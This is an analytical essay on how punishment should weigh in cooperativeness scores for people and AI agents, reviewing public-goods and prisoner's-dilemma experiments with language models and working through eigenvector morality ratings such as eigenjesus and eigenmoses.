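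A free-rider then expects one and a half of his three partners to be punishers. If he keeps his 20 tokens, he gains 12 but expects to lose 13.5, because each punisher would take 9 from him. If he cares about money and knows the odds, he contributes, and so does every other free-rider. Without the punishers, half the population would give nothing. Contributions therefore depend on the punishers even though the correlation between the two dispositions is zero. In this example, free-riders contribute if punishers make up more than 44% of the population, regardless of how many punishers would contribute without a threat.

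Weber and colleagues similarly conclude from their results that sustaining cooperation depends on enough people punishing, whether or not those people are cooperative by disposition. If free-riders punish too, more people share the burden of enforcement than theorists had assumed. A strong-reciprocity theorist can therefore accept all these findings and still count punishment toward cooperativeness.

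A positive correlation would not have proved the theorist right either. Even if the most generous members of a group were also the quickest to punish, their punishment might start feuds or do more harm than good. The correlation would make the score more consistent, but the evaluator would still need evidence that punishing helped.

Theorists must give up the claim that cooperating and punishing reflect a single trait. Some economic models include this claim by using one number for each person to govern both returning kindness and punishing unkindness. Many evolutionary models make a related assumption by leaving out agents who punish without being willing to cooperate. In the model by Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, for instance, every punisher also contributes. No type in that model fits the Nottingham students who would contribute nothing unless threatened, but punished others for contributing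 too little.

If punishing defectors and cooperating do not reflect a single trait, the case for counting punishment in an agent's favor depends on how it affects the group. An evaluator can still reward an agent for punishing defectors where that raises welfare, but cannot infer that the agent would contribute when nobody could punish it. To find that out, the evaluator has to test the agent without a punishment stage.

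## What happens when AI agents can punish?

Human dispositions are only an indirect guide to those of AI agents, so researchers have begun to test how AI agents behave when they can punish. In experiments with language models so far, the option to punish has lowered cooperation more often than it has raised it. But most of the models are small or old, and each group usually consists of copies of a single model.

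### From trained agents to language models

Some earlier experiments used reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error which actions earn the most. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, put five such agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each round, agents could punish their own partners (direct punishment), agents in other pairs (third-party punishment), or both, depending on the version. Dasgupta and Musolesi ran each version twenty times, and each run lasted 2,000 episodes of ten rounds.

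Direct punishment promoted cooperation, third-party punishment promoted it more, and the two together promoted it most. But populations with only direct punishment earned the highest total reward.

The rules strongly favoured punishing defectors over cooperators. An agent gave up 10 units to take 3 from its target. If the target was a defector, the punisher got back 7 units under one set of rules, for a net loss of 3, and 12 under another, for a net gain of 2. If the target was a cooperator, the punisher got nothing back and lost reputation. With the larger bonus, punishing a defector is not costly punishment, because the punisher profits. Counting that bonus in the total can also hide the damage, since a punishment destroys 13 units but the total falls by only 1. The experiment shows that agents can learn to punish defectors when the environment rewards them for it, but it gives little evidence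 of what they would do without the reward.

Language models, by contrast, bring dispositions from their training to the first round. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (December 2024), Vallinder and Hughes had agents interact repeatedly and applied selection from one generation to the next. The option to punish helped one model's population but not the others, so a result from a single model is a poor guide to language models in general.

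### Rewards instead of punishments

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave language models the choice that Gürerk and colleagues had given people. In each of fifteen rounds, seven copies of one model chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Each agent had 20 tokens it could contribute to its group, and the experimenters multiplied the group's contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally among its members. In the sanctioning group, agents could also spend up to 20 extra tokens on rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent gave the target 1 token as a reward or took away 3 as a punishment. If nobody punished, each agent earned 52 tokens a round when everybody contributed everything and 40 when nobody contributed.

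The researchers ran the experiment between January and March 2025. They compared four conventional models with reasoning models from OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini series, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They ran o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Contribution | Punishments per reward | Earnings | Lost to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Conventional models* | | | | |
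| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 | 48.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0.06 | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0.05 | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0.50 | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| *Reasoning models* | | | | |
| o3-mini (low) | 9.3 | 0.22 | 43.7 | 1.9 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 0.08 | 43.5 | 2.1 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 11.1 | 0.71 | 41.5 | 5.2 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 | 39.8 | 3.4 |
| o3-mini (high) | 12.6 | 0.88 | 37.0 | 10.6 |

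(Contributions, earnings and losses are in tokens per agent per round.)

The last column shows how far average earnings fell below what they would have been without punishment, which is 40 plus 0.6 times the average contribution. Under the rules, a contributed token adds 0.6 to the total, a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, and a token spent on punishment destroys 4. The losses are approximate because the published earnings per round and totals differ by up to 1.5 tokens a round.

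All the models rewarded more often than they punished, whereas the people in the original experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward. Three of the four conventional models punished very little relative to how much they rewarded. The exception, GPT-4o-mini, contributed about a token more than GPT-4o but earned almost 7 tokens less because of punishment. At high effort, o3-mini likewise contributed more than at low effort but earned less, and ended up below the 40 tokens it would have had if no agent had contributed or punished.

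Every reasoning model contributed less than every conventional one, but not all reasoning models free-rode. While o1-mini gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions and o1-preview in 51%, o3-mini at medium effort and the conventional models never gave so little. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run.

The experiment cannot show how punishment affected cooperation, because at least one agent could punish in every condition. Some evidence suggests that the threat of punishment mattered little to Llama, the most cooperative model. Llama contributed 18.7 tokens under the usual rules. In single runs, it contributed 18.8 when each punishment token took only 1 from its target and 18.5 when punishing cost three times as much. If the threat had kept its contributions high, weakening the punishment should have lowered them.

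The models also gave written reasons for their choices. About 31% of the cooperative models' reasons for sanctioning decisions mentioned avoiding retaliation or punishment, even though the researchers shuffled labels every round to keep the agents from tracking one another. Another language model, GPT-4o, classified these reasons. A model's stated reason also may not be what produced its choice.

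### Small models in the standard game

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, August 2026) directly compares play with and without punishment. The study tested twelve models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. The largest, Qwen3-32B, has 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Four copies of a model played ten rounds with the same payoffs and punishment rules as the worked round.

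Punishment lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison. The largest fall was 53% of the endowment, or about 10.6 tokens out of 20. In a typical model, agents punished in 97% of runs and spent 2.5 tokens each per round. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B never punished, and their contributions didn't change. These are apparently the two models left out of the analysis, which excluded comparisons in which contributions never varied.

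Among the eleven models with enough data, those that spent more on punishment had larger falls in contributions. The rank correlation was −0.84, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites. If the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about −0.96 to −0.5. But seven of the eleven belong to the Qwen series, so they probably share training data and methods, and the true uncertainty is larger.

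Bin Tareaf concludes that these agents respond to punishment in the opposite way to people, but the correlation does not establish this. Heavy punishment may lower contributions, but low contributions may also provoke punishment, and a model that misunderstands the game may punish at random and contribute erratically. As in the Zurich experiment, the comparison between games with and without a punishment stage is stronger evidence, and it supports the claim that having the option to punish lowered contributions in four models.

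Even that effect may depend on details of the prompt. Without punishment, presenting Qwen2.5-7B's assigned persona as a table instead of a sentence raised its contributions by 21 percentage points. In the prisoner's dilemma, listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 points. Bin Tareaf therefore classifies all the public goods results as exploratory.

The groups also differed from human groups before anyone could punish. Contributions usually decline in human groups, but they declined in only one of the eleven models' groups. In eight models' groups, contributions ended at 78% of the endowment or more without any punishment, so punishment could do little to raise them.

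### Whom do the models punish?

Punishment might fail because agents aim it at the wrong targets. Teo (2026) measured this in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a draft from June 2026. Teo tested six sizes of one model family, Qwen 2.5, in groups of four copies of the same model, with the same payoffs and punishment rules as before. The third column of figures below gives the change in final contributions when agents could punish. The last column shows how much more punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed, so a positive number means higher contributors were punished more.

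| Parameters (billions) | Final contribution without punishment | With punishment | Change | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

Models of all six sizes contributed slightly less with punishment than without it, whereas people in the human experiments Teo uses for comparison contributed about 12 tokens more. Three of the six models clearly punished higher contributors more, which resembles antisocial punishment in people. Two showed almost no pattern, and the largest, with 32 billion parameters, mostly punished low contributors.

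In people, antisocial punishment often looks like revenge, but the models showed little sign of this. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. Teo adds that the models that punished high contributors most did so from the first round, before anyone had punished them. That is true of the models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, but the one with 7 billion punished low contributors more in the first round and high contributors more over the whole game.

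A simpler explanation for the absence of revenge is that the agents may not have known they had been punished. The contribution instructions that Teo reproduces do not mention a punishment stage, and the punishment instructions do not state whether anybody has punished the agent. If the agents received no other notice, they could at most have seen that their earnings were lower than expected, so they could not have contributed out of fear of punishment or taken revenge for it. In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, by contrast, each agent's history listed the punishments it had received.

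Teo also reports that the models gave their punishment decisions as free text, and that the software recorded a zero when it could not extract a number. The recorded amount of punishment is therefore a lower bound. Teo argues that this hardly affects the measures of targeting and revenge, but even randomly distributed false zeros would pull both measures towards zero. If 40% of answers were unreadable, for example, the measured targeting slope would be only 60% of the true one. If failures were more common for some targets than for others, the direction could be wrong too.

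The wording of the sanction also changed the results. The figures above come from a version that called it a "deduction". When Teo called it a "fee", the 7-billion-parameter model contributed 16.03 tokens in the final round, slightly more than without punishment. With "points", the 14-billion-parameter model contributed 5.92, compared with 10.70 for "punishment". No word consistently raised or lowered contributions across model sizes, which counts against the idea that models simply react to harsh language. But the differences between words were often as large as the effect of adding the punishment stage.

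### Punishing a stranger's unfairness

Punishment can also do more harm than good because of what the punisher gives up. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested how far models take this into account. They told an observer with 10 points that one player had divided 30 points with another. The split ranged from equal to 20–10 in the divider's favour. The observer could give up a stated number of points, from 0 to 9, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. They compared 1,017 people with 1,017 agents for each of four models: GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each agent received a persona based on one of the human participants.

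The models punished more often than people did. People punished more as the split became more unfair and less as the cost of punishing rose. The models' punishment jumped as soon as the split changed from 15:15 to 16:14, then stayed high however unfair the split became. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were less sensitive to cost than people but more sensitive than DeepSeek-V3. GPT-3.5 tended to punish more when punishing cost more.

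An observer who pays 9 points to punish a 16:14 split keeps 1 point, and the divider loses all 16, so 25 of the 40 points disappear. The divider goes from 2 points ahead of the other player to 14 points behind. This looks like the disproportionate punishment that Taylor's definition of punitiveness describes, but the game exaggerates it because the observer could not choose a smaller penalty.

Liu and colleagues also found that both people and models punished more when asked to rate their emotions before deciding. The increase was larger in three of the four models than in people. Liu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models use something like emotion to make decisions. A simpler possibility is that a question about feelings draws attention to the unfairness. Either way, an evaluator who adds such a question would measure more punishment from the same model.

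Each decision involved new players who never met again, so the experiment cannot show whether punishment would have improved anyone's later behaviour. A player who divides unfairly is also not quite a defector. The results describe how readily these models punish and how little the price deters them, which matters to an evaluator even without evidence about group welfare.

### Enforcement without punishers

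Some tests give agents ways to protect themselves besides punishment. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) describes a market of 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents, each of which produced one of three goods and needed the other two. When an agent received an offer, it could accept, refuse, or take the goods without delivering its own. Ng and Shen prompted the agents to care only about their own total payoff. They compared eight conditions over 200 rounds, adding a growing number of disruptive agents that followed fixed rules. In one condition, agents could pay to sanction one another. Other conditions included reputations, binding contracts and mediation.

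Mediation performed best. Both agents could hand a trade to a neutral program, which carried it out on terms the agents had voted for in advance. When both did so, neither could take the goods without giving what it owed, so there was no defector to punish. The most effective of six attacks on the market lowered honest agents' payoffs by only 13.3%.

Under the contracts, an agent that broke the agreement paid its victim 6 units. Unlike costly punishment, this penalty destroyed nothing, and the victim gave up nothing to enforce it. This fits Guala's point that institutions can lower the cost of enforcement. The experiment is less informative about dispositions, since an agent that relies on a mediator may be no more cooperative than one that would punish. It also used only one model, first released in 2024.

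### Do spending and targeting explain the losses?

The rule derived earlier applies to all three public goods experiments, so a group gains from punishment only if contributions rise by more than 6⅔ tokens for each token spent. Agents in Bin Tareaf's study typically spent 2.5 tokens each per round, so the average contribution would have to rise by almost 17 tokens, out of a maximum of 20. Eight models were already contributing 78% or more in the final round without punishment. Their contributions in that round could rise by at most 4.4 tokens, enough to offset about 0.7 tokens of punishment. At the typical level of spending, a group of these agents would be worse off in that round, however well its members chose whom to punish.

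Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. Among the nine versions, those with more punishments per reward tended to earn less, with a rank correlation of −0.92. They also tended to contribute less, but that correlation is only −0.38, which could easily be chance with nine versions. Models that relied more on punishment therefore earned less mainly because punishment destroyed earnings, and it is much less clear that lower contributions played a part.

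Spending on punishment thus predicts low group earnings well in these populations, but partly because punishment itself reduces earnings. It would be a poor predictor where contributions would otherwise collapse and agents respond to threats. People also lost money by punishing in the ten-round games described earlier, but their contributions rose, while the models' contributions often fell.

Poor targeting explains only part of that difference. Bin Tareaf does not report whom the agents punished, so the evidence comes from the one model family that Teo tested. In that family, contributions fell by about 2 tokens in each of the three model sizes that punished high contributors most. But they fell most, by 2.32 tokens, in a model with no clear targets, and they also fell slightly in the model that mostly punished low contributors.

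Groups of copies also give punishers little chance to choose the right target. If all four copies contribute 10 tokens, there is no low contributor, and any punishment is antisocial by definition. Mixed groups would be a fairer test. An experimenter could go further by scripting one member to defect and the others to punish only that defector, after telling every agent how the punishment works. If a language model in the defector's place still did not contribute more after being punished, the problem would be its response to punishment rather than the punishers' choice of target.

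The answer may change with newer models. The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and Bin Tareaf warns that the study does not establish how frontier models behave. Teo found that the Qwen models did not reliably defect in a final round, when they could no longer lose future cooperation by defecting, but cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which more capable models did. A model that can detect when a threat has expired may also respond to one that is still in force. Punishment could then deter more capable models where it failed to deter these smaller ones, though the same ability could help them calculate that they do best by leaving the punishing to others.

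## How does the sign change cooperativeness scores and rankings?

The simplest way to include punishment in a cooperativeness score is to add it to the rate of cooperation. Let c be the share of occasions on which an agent cooperates, p its readiness to punish on a scale from 0 to 1, and w the weight the evaluator gives to punishing. The score is then

S = c + w·p,

and the sign of punishment is the sign of w. (Whether c and p belong in one sum at all depends partly on how they correlate.)

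Three hypothetical agents differ in how often they cooperate (c) and punish (p). Agent A nearly always cooperates and seldom punishes (c = 0.95, p = 0.10). Agent B cooperates somewhat less and punishes readily (c = 0.80, p = 0.70). Agent X seldom cooperates and punishes almost everyone it meets, including contributors (c = 0.30, p = 0.90).

| Weight | A | B | X | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.85 | 0.10 | −0.60 | A, B, X |
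| 0 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.30 | A, B, X |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.75 | B, A, X |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.50 | 1.20 | B, X, A |
| 3 | 1.25 | 2.90 | 3.00 | X, B, A |

### Where two agents change places

A and B have the same score when 0.95 + 0.10w = 0.80 + 0.70w, which gives w = 0.25. In general, the order reverses at

w = (c_A − c_B)/(p_B − p_A),

which is A's lead in cooperating divided by B's lead in punishing. X passes A at about 0.81 and passes B at 2.5. Choosing a positive sign therefore does not settle the ranking. At a weight of 0.1, punishing raises every agent's score, but A still leads B by 0.96 to 0.87.

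A negative weight doesn't change the order of these three agents, because in any pair the one that cooperates more also punishes less. It can change the order if we add a fourth agent that cooperates as rarely as X and never punishes (0.30, 0). This agent scores 0.30 at every weight, while B scores less than that once w is below about −0.71, and only 0.10 at w = −1. A strongly negative weight can therefore rank an agent that usually defects above one that usually cooperates and punishes defectors.

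The reversal point also depends on the units. If the evaluator recorded punishment on a scale from 0 to 10, with A at 1 and B at 7, B would pass A at a weight of 0.025. When the weight is close to the reversal point, small errors in measuring cooperation can also change the ranking. At w = 0.2, A leads B by 0.97 to 0.94, but if B's true cooperation rate were 0.85 instead of 0.80, B would lead with 0.99.

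X is a more serious problem because, at a weight of 1, it outranks A, which cooperates more than three times as often. Counting only the punishment of defectors would leave X's value at 0.90, since X punishes defectors and contributors at the same rate. The evaluator has to show each agent both defectors and contributors, and subtract its readiness to punish contributors from its readiness to punish defectors. If A and B punish only defectors, they keep their values of 0.10 and 0.70, while X's falls to 0.90 − 0.90 = 0. At a weight of 1, the order is then B (1.50), A (1.05), X (0.30).

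Some of the people Herrmann and colleagues studied and some of the models Teo tested are somewhat like X. Simple subtraction may score them too high, since each point of antisocial punishment seems to do more harm than a point of punishment for low contributors does good.

### When retaliating is itself a defection

Many scores have no separate term for punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can punish a defector only by defecting too, which lowers its own cooperation rate. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), a study of language model agents, defines its "morality score" for this game as the share of rounds in which the agent cooperates. Against a partner that defects in all ten rounds, an unconditional cooperator scores 1, an agent that cooperates in the first round and then defects scores 0.1, and an agent that always defects scores 0. Withdrawing cooperation therefore has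 a strongly negative sign, even though the formula has no term for it.

The same study also measures how closely an agent follows its partner, as the share of rounds after the first in which it repeats the partner's previous move. In the ten-round match just described, the agent that withdraws scores 1 and the unconditional cooperator scores 0, so their order reverses. But the agent that always defects also scores 1. When the only partner is a defector, an agent that refuses only defectors behaves almost the same as one that refuses everybody, so the evaluator also needs a cooperative partner to tell them apart.

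### Rating agents by the company they keep

A better score would take account of whom an agent refuses to cooperate with. Observers who use stern judging do this one encounter at a time, while those who use image scoring condemn every refusal. In his June 2014 blog post *Eigenmorality*, Aaronson, a computer scientist, proposed a way to rate everyone at once. He started from the idea that a moral person cooperates with moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones.

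The definition is circular, since one must already know who is moral in order to apply it. Google's PageRank faced the same difficulty, because it treats a web page as important if other important pages link to it. The solution is to give everyone the same rating at first, recalculate each rating from the ratings of those the person cooperated with, and repeat until the ratings settle. If mᵢⱼ measures how cooperatively player i treated player j, the final ratings v satisfy

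x·vᵢ = mᵢ₁v₁ + mᵢ₂v₂ + … + mᵢₙvₙ.

Each round of recalculation multiplies all the ratings by x once their proportions have settled. In linear algebra, the list of ratings is an eigenvector and x is its eigenvalue.

Aaronson's former student Tyler Singer-Clark programmed the idea for his undergraduate thesis at MIT. The two of them defined two ratings, which differ only in the scale they use for m:

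- Eigenjesus rates an agent's treatment of a partner from 0 (never cooperated) to 1 (always cooperated). No rating can then be negative, so an agent never loses by cooperating.
- Eigenmoses uses a scale from −1 to 1. Persistent defectors can have negative ratings, in which case an agent gains by defecting against them and loses by cooperating with them.

Singer-Clark (2014) wrote *Morality metrics on iterated prisoner's dilemma players* to show that one can define several moral views precisely and then compare their judgements of the same behaviour, not to defend either view of punishment.

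### Four players under four ratings

The Axelrod library, an open-source package for running prisoner's dilemma tournaments, provides both ratings. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2016) describe the library in *An open reproducible framework for the study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma*. The library's documentation page *Calculate Morality Metrics* gives an example with four players. Cooperator always cooperates and Defector always defects. Tit For Tat copies its partner's last move. Grudger cooperates until its partner defects, then always defects.

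Each match lasts 200 rounds. Tit For Tat and Grudger cooperate with Defector only in the first round, so their cooperation rate with it is 1/200, or 0.005. The rows below show how often each player cooperated with each partner, including a copy of itself.

| Player | With Cooperator | With Defector | With Tit For Tat | With Grudger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Defector | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
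| Tit For Tat | 1 | 0.005 | 1 | 1 |
| Grudger | 1 | 0.005 | 1 | 1 |

The library uses these matches to calculate a plain cooperation rating, the two eigenvector ratings, and a "good partner" rating, which is the share of matches in which a player cooperated at least as often as its partner.

| Player | Plain cooperation | Good partner | Eigenjesus | Eigenmoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
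| Defector | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.37 |
| Tit For Tat | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Grudger | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| *Sign of refusing Defector* | Negative | Zero | Zero | Positive |

Cooperator and Tit For Tat behave differently only towards Defector. Cooperator therefore ranks above, level with or below Tit For Tat over the same 200 rounds, depending on how the rating treats Tit For Tat's refusal to keep cooperating with Defector.

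Defector's eigenjesus rating is 0 because it never cooperates, so how the other strategies treat it doesn't affect their ratings. The other three always cooperate with one another, so their ratings are equal. The library scales the ratings so that their squares add up to 1, which makes each of the three 1/√3, or about 0.58.

For eigenmoses, the library doubles each cooperation rate and subtracts 1. A rate of 1 stays at 1, a rate of 0 becomes −1, and 0.005 becomes −0.99. Let a be Cooperator's rating, d Defector's, and t the rating of both Tit For Tat and Grudger, whose rows are identical. Then

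x·a = a + d + 2t

x·d = −a − d − 2t

x·t = a − 0.99d + 2t.

The right-hand sides of the first two equations are exact opposites, so d = −a. The first equation then becomes x·a = 2t, so t = x·a/2. Putting both into the third gives

x² − 2x − 3.98 = 0,

whose larger solution is x = 1 + √4.98, or about 3.23. Tit For Tat's rating is therefore about 1.62 times Cooperator's. For the squares to add up to 1, a must be 0.37, which makes d −0.37 and t 0.60, as in the table.

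We can also use these ratings to break down each player's total by partner. Each entry below is how the player treated a partner, multiplied by that partner's rating.

| Player | From Cooperator | From Defector | From Tit For Tat | From Grudger | Sum | Sum divided by 3.23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 0.37 | −0.37 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.37 |
| Defector | −0.37 | 0.37 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −1.20 | −0.37 |
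| Tit For Tat | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.94 | 0.60 |

Cooperator loses 0.37 by helping Defector, while Tit For Tat gains 0.37 by refusing to help it. Defector also gains 0.37 by defecting against its own copy, because the rating rewards any player, including a bad one, for treating bad players badly.

### Singer-Clark's tournament

Singer-Clark ran a larger tournament with several variants of tit-for-tat, other well-known strategies, and players that always cooperated, always defected or chose at random. According to Aaronson, the player that always cooperated came first on eigenjesus and the one that always defected came last, which follows from the mathematics. Tit-for-tat came somewhere in the middle, with its more generous variants above it.

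On eigenmoses, the player that always cooperated fell below the median. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after its partner has defected twice in a row, came first, and ordinary tit-for-tat came sixth. The player that always defected still came last, although this time the formula did not guarantee that result.

A positive sign therefore did not favour the quickest retaliator. Tit-for-two-tats still stops cooperating with persistent defectors, whose ratings are low, but it doesn't retaliate for a single defection by a partner that mostly cooperates. Retaliating against a partner with a positive rating lowers a player's score under eigenmoses too, which probably explains why the more patient player did better.

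Tit For Tat tied with Cooperator on eigenjesus in the library's example but fell behind it in this tournament. The difference comes from partners that defect only some of the time. If a player that cooperates at random in half of the rounds replaces Defector in the four-player example, that player has a positive eigenjesus rating, so refusing to cooperate with it lowers a player's own rating. The ratings become 0.60 for Cooperator, 0.55 for Tit For Tat and 0.51 for Grudger. Eigenmoses treats cooperating half the time as neutral and scores it as 0, so the random player's rating is 0 and the other three tie at 0.58. The mathematics doesn't determine the neutral point, so an evaluator has to choose it on moral grounds. An evaluator who set it at 80% would penalise players for cooperating with the random player.

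### A test needs somebody to forgive

In the library's example, Grudger ties with Tit For Tat on every rating, although Grudger never forgives a defection and Tit For Tat forgives as soon as its partner cooperates again. The two behave identically because no partner in that example ever defects and then cooperates.

Suppose the evaluator replaces Defector with a player that defects in the first round and cooperates in the other 199. Tit For Tat retaliates once and then cooperates, for a cooperation rate of 0.995 with this partner. Grudger defects in all 199 remaining rounds, for a rate of 0.005. Cooperator, Tit For Tat and the new player all have eigenmoses ratings of about 0.56, while Grudger's falls to 0.24. The rating can penalise endless retaliation, but only if another player provokes it and then cooperates.

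The ratings also depend on the number of defectors. In the original example, Tit For Tat's eigenmoses rating is 1.6 times Cooperator's. With a second Defector, it is 2.2 times as high, because Cooperator now helps two players with negative ratings. With no Defector, everybody cooperates in every round and all the ratings are equal. With three Defectors, the repeated calculation alternates between ratings that put Cooperator on top and ratings that put Tit For Tat and Grudger on top, instead of converging, so the evaluator needs another rule to choose one solution of the equations.

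Rankings by payoff also depend on which strategies are playing. Tit-for-tat won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments around 1980, but Knight (2025), in *A new preprint*, reports that it did not win a tournament among more than 250 strategies. The best performer from Axelrod's second tournament came 16th. A published rating is therefore incomplete without a list of the partners.

### Who started it?

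The eigenvector ratings use only how many times each player cooperated with each partner, so they ignore who defected first. When Ann accidentally defects, she and Bob, the two tit-for-tat players described earlier, take turns retaliating. Their cooperation rates towards each other end up nearly the same, so the ratings treat them alike even though Ann's mistake started the retaliation.

In a more troubling example from Aaronson, 98% of players are always nice to one another and always cruel to the other 2%, whom they recognise by some trivial feature. The 2% are nice to one another and cruel to the majority in return. Under both ratings, the majority counts as good and the minority as bad.

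In a game with 100 players split into groups of 98 and 2, eigenmoses counts each player's treatment of its own group as 1 and its treatment of the other group as −1. If everyone starts with a rating of 1, each member of the majority receives 98 − 2 = 96 in the first round, and each member of the minority receives 2 − 98 = −96. Later rounds keep the same proportions, so the ratings after scaling are 0.1 and −0.1. Under eigenjesus they are about 0.1 and 0. The ratings differ even though the two groups behave in exactly the same way and differ only in size.

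If 51 players face 49, the first calculation gives 2 and −2, which again scale to 0.1 and −0.1. A margin of two players therefore produces the same eigenmoses scores as a margin of 96.

Eigenmoses also penalises a member of the majority who is kind to the minority. If one of the 98 cooperates with everyone and the others carry on as before, her rating is about 4% lower than the rest of the majority's, because she has helped players with negative ratings. Eigenjesus rates her the same as the rest of the majority. A positive sign can therefore reward persecution when the majority's behaviour determines who counts as a defector, and a zero sign gives no credit for refusing to join in.

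Aaronson credits the computer scientist Luca Trevisan with pointing out that the ratings cannot distinguish a crime syndicate, hated for its crimes, from an equally large ethnic minority that the majority hates only for being different. As a first fix, Aaronson suggests that a moral agent should defect first only against those it has good reason to believe are immoral. The evaluator would then need to record the order of moves and what each agent knew. In Singer-Clark's tournament, players knew only how a partner had treated them, so they could not have refused to cooperate with someone for mistreating others.

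The repair would help with a majority that attacked without cause. But it does not settle when an agent should forgive, or whether an agent has a duty to defect against an immoral partner or is merely allowed to. The evaluator still has to decide the second question, because a duty would make the sign for punishment positive, while mere permission would make it zero.

### These ratings measure withdrawal

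Tit For Tat punishes Defector only by ceasing to cooperate, which involves no sacrifice. So although Aaronson describes eigenmoses as rewarding punishment, a good rating is evidence only that an agent withdraws from defectors. It doesn't show whether the agent would accept a loss to harm them.

To include costly punishment, an evaluator would have to assign it a value from −1 to 1. If the evaluator scored both defecting and punishing as −1 in the three-move game of Dreber and colleagues, an agent that punished every defection would get the same rating as one that only withdrew cooperation, although punishing is far more destructive. If costly punishment scored lower than withdrawal, eigenmoses would raise the agent's rating more for punishing a player with a negative rating than for withdrawing, even when withdrawal would have protected the agent just as well.

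An agent that keeps cooperating while giving up some of its own payoff to reduce a defector's is even harder to classify. Its cooperation rate is 1, so eigenmoses would rate it like Cooperator and penalise it for helping the defector it is trying to deter.

### Averaging over every possible partner

Molnar, Hammond and Fu (2023), in *Reactive means in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, criticise Singer-Clark's ratings because the ratings do not account for mistakes, the order of moves or games with more complicated choices. They object mainly that a player's rating depends on which players it meets. They propose measures that average a player's long-run behaviour over a class of partners, so the player's score does not depend on the other entrants in a tournament.

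Each partner in this class is described by two probabilities, its chance of cooperating after the player has cooperated and its chance of cooperating after the player has defected. Every combination of the two counts equally. Molnar and colleagues define four measures:

- The cooperation rate is the share of rounds in which the player cooperates in the long run.
- Niceness is the probability that, after a round in which both cooperate, the partner is the first to defect.
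- Responsiveness is the player's chance of cooperating after a cooperative move minus its chance of cooperating after a defection.
- Reciprocity is the probability that the player's move matches the partner's previous one.

From their formulas, we can work out the values for three familiar players.

| Player | Cooperation rate | Niceness | Responsiveness | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
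| Tit For Tat | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Defector | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Even when scores don't depend on particular partners, an evaluator still has to choose the sign. Cooperator scores higher than Tit For Tat on cooperation rate, the same on niceness, and lower on responsiveness and reciprocity. On those last two measures it ties with Defector, because neither strategy adjusts to what its partner does, so an evaluator who used either measure alone could not tell an agent that always helps from one that never does.

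The average over all partners also reflects a choice of field, because it gives every combination equal weight, and that field is unusually hostile. Tit For Tat cooperates in only half of its rounds there, whereas two Tit For Tat players that make no mistakes always cooperate. The formulas also leave out players with longer memories, such as Grudger. The resulting rating stays the same from one tournament to the next, but it may be a poor guide to how the agent would treat the partners it will actually meet.

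### A study of language models

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) used these ratings to study language models. They entered models in a tournament against 240 classical strategies. Matches lasted either 50 rounds or an uncertain number, with a 5% chance of ending after each round. Each pairing played 20 times. They conclude that the models were nice, generous and ready to retaliate, like the most successful classical strategies.

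The study defines good partner, eigenjesus and eigenmoses ratings but publishes no eigenjesus or eigenmoses values. Its table of metrics lists cooperation, good partner, forgiveness, retaliation and generosity for 13 classical strategies and no language models. The study therefore does not establish how any language model would rank under a positive, negative or zero sign. Some of the table's values, in percent, are as follows.

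| Strategy | Cooperation | Good partner | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Tit For Tat | 78.3 | 67.1 | 100.0 |
| Random | 49.6 | 64.5 | 37.6 |
| First by Joss | 2.4 | 85.7 | 100.0 |
| Always Defect | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

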